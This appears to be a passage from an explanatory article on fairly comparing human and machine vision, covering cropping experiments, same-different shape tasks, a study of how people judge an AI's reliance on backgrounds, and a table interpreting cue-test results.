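Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. The second is the easiest to apply to cue tests. Some classifiers confidently label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seems absurd to people who can describe the patterns freely. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the classifiers' labels, people agreed with the machines more often than chance. Similarly, if the answer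 list in a cue test includes the action associated with the background, both people and models could be drawn to that answer.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how much adapting a task to the model can change the comparison. Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 points on average, while computer models' accuracy on the same crops fell by only 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses critical features that the models lack. Funke and colleagues then let a network, BagNet-33, select its own crops by a similar procedure, and its probability for the correct answer fell by 99 points on average.

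The cropping procedure guarantees some drop for both people and models, because it stops where recognition fails. The original difference came largely from testing the models on crops chosen for people. Cue tests often have the opposite problem. If a tester selects scenes because they mislead a model, people will probably look more resistant to the cues than they are. A fairer test would choose scenes without using people's or models' answers, or would also include the scenes that mislead people most.

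The two papers disagree about the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. Firestone considers it an example of a deep difference between people and networks, because people learn it from a few examples and nine networks failed even after extensive training. Funke and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, to high accuracy on such problems with 28,000 images, which Firestone considers an inefficient, brute-force solution. Funke and colleagues reply in effect that counting examples is unfair because people have a lifetime of visual training. Both points seem right, and the case shows the risk of extending a conclusion from the tested models to all models of that kind.

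### Are people the right standard?

People are a reasonable standard for what a question like "Is this a waterbird?" means, because people ask it and the correct answers normally come from human labels. If people can answer from the object despite a misleading background, the object provides enough evidence, and a model whose accuracy changes greatly with the background has failed to use it. Users will also expect a model to handle scenes they find easy.

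But people make mistakes too, and a model's mistake can be harmful even if people share it. If chest drains misled radiologists as often as they misled a classifier, the classifier would still miss untreated patients. A model could also use context better than people do, and penalising every departure from human behaviour would treat this as a fault. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* also warns of "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A tester who assumes without checking that people would ignore the background may be making this mistake.

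People are also unreliable judges of whether an AI should have used a background. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI that classified photographs of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with an explanation consisting of five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original photograph, this suggested that the AI had used the background, whereas varied backgrounds suggested that it had not. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

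| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A robust AI should keep the three relevant features the same and let the background vary. Participants preferred consistency in those features but showed no clear overall preference about the background. Of the 59 participants, 40 gave same and varied backgrounds average ratings less than 5 points apart, 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred variation. When the images showed the same action but varied in both distance and direction, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. An instruction video had warned them that overly similar images raised doubts about robustness.

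Müller and Klausing conclude that people may not notice when an AI relies on irrelevant features. They also suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of which features matter for danger and ignored the background. The participants were not railway experts, and all the photographs came from one testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only superficially. On a real railway, the surroundings can help a train driver judge danger.

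The study is a good reason not to use people's opinions of an AI as the standard. It is much weaker evidence against using people's own answers, because someone can recognise a gull in a forest without noticing that an AI relied on the trees. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) separates the question of how to compare models with people fairly from the question of whether models should be like people at all. For cue tests, human answers are most useful for the third step, showing that the picture contains enough evidence. Human testing on the same pictures can't show whether the cue will mislead in practice, because that depends on the setting.

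### What each pattern of results permits

The conclusions in this table assume that the correct answer is clear and that the changes are larger than chance would produce.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as much under a matched control edit as with the contradicting cue | The editing explains the loss, and the test gives no evidence of reliance on the cue |
| No swing, and neutral accuracy is high | The model relies little on this cue in these pictures, but may rely on others |
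| No swing, and neutral accuracy is near chance | The test is uninformative, because the model may be unable to do the task or detect the cue |
| In yes/no questions, the cue changes how often the model says "yes" but not d′ | The cue shifts the response bias without changing how well the model tells present from absent objects |
| The swing is large for blurred objects and disappears for clear ones | The model uses context sensibly, and the swing is not evidence of a shortcut |
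| The swing stays large for clear objects, and people have almost none | The model gives the cue too much influence, which is a shortcut if the cue's usual link to the answer is incidental to the task |
| The swing stays large for clear objects, and people have a similar one | The question may be ambiguous, or people and the model may share an error, so the tester should check the items |
| The model's swing is larger than people's in points but similar in log-odds | The cue causes the model more errors, but different starting accuracies may explain why |
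| The model gives the cue's answer although a simple classifier can read the right one from its internal activity | The information is present but doesn't determine the answer, so the failure may be one of performance and not competence |
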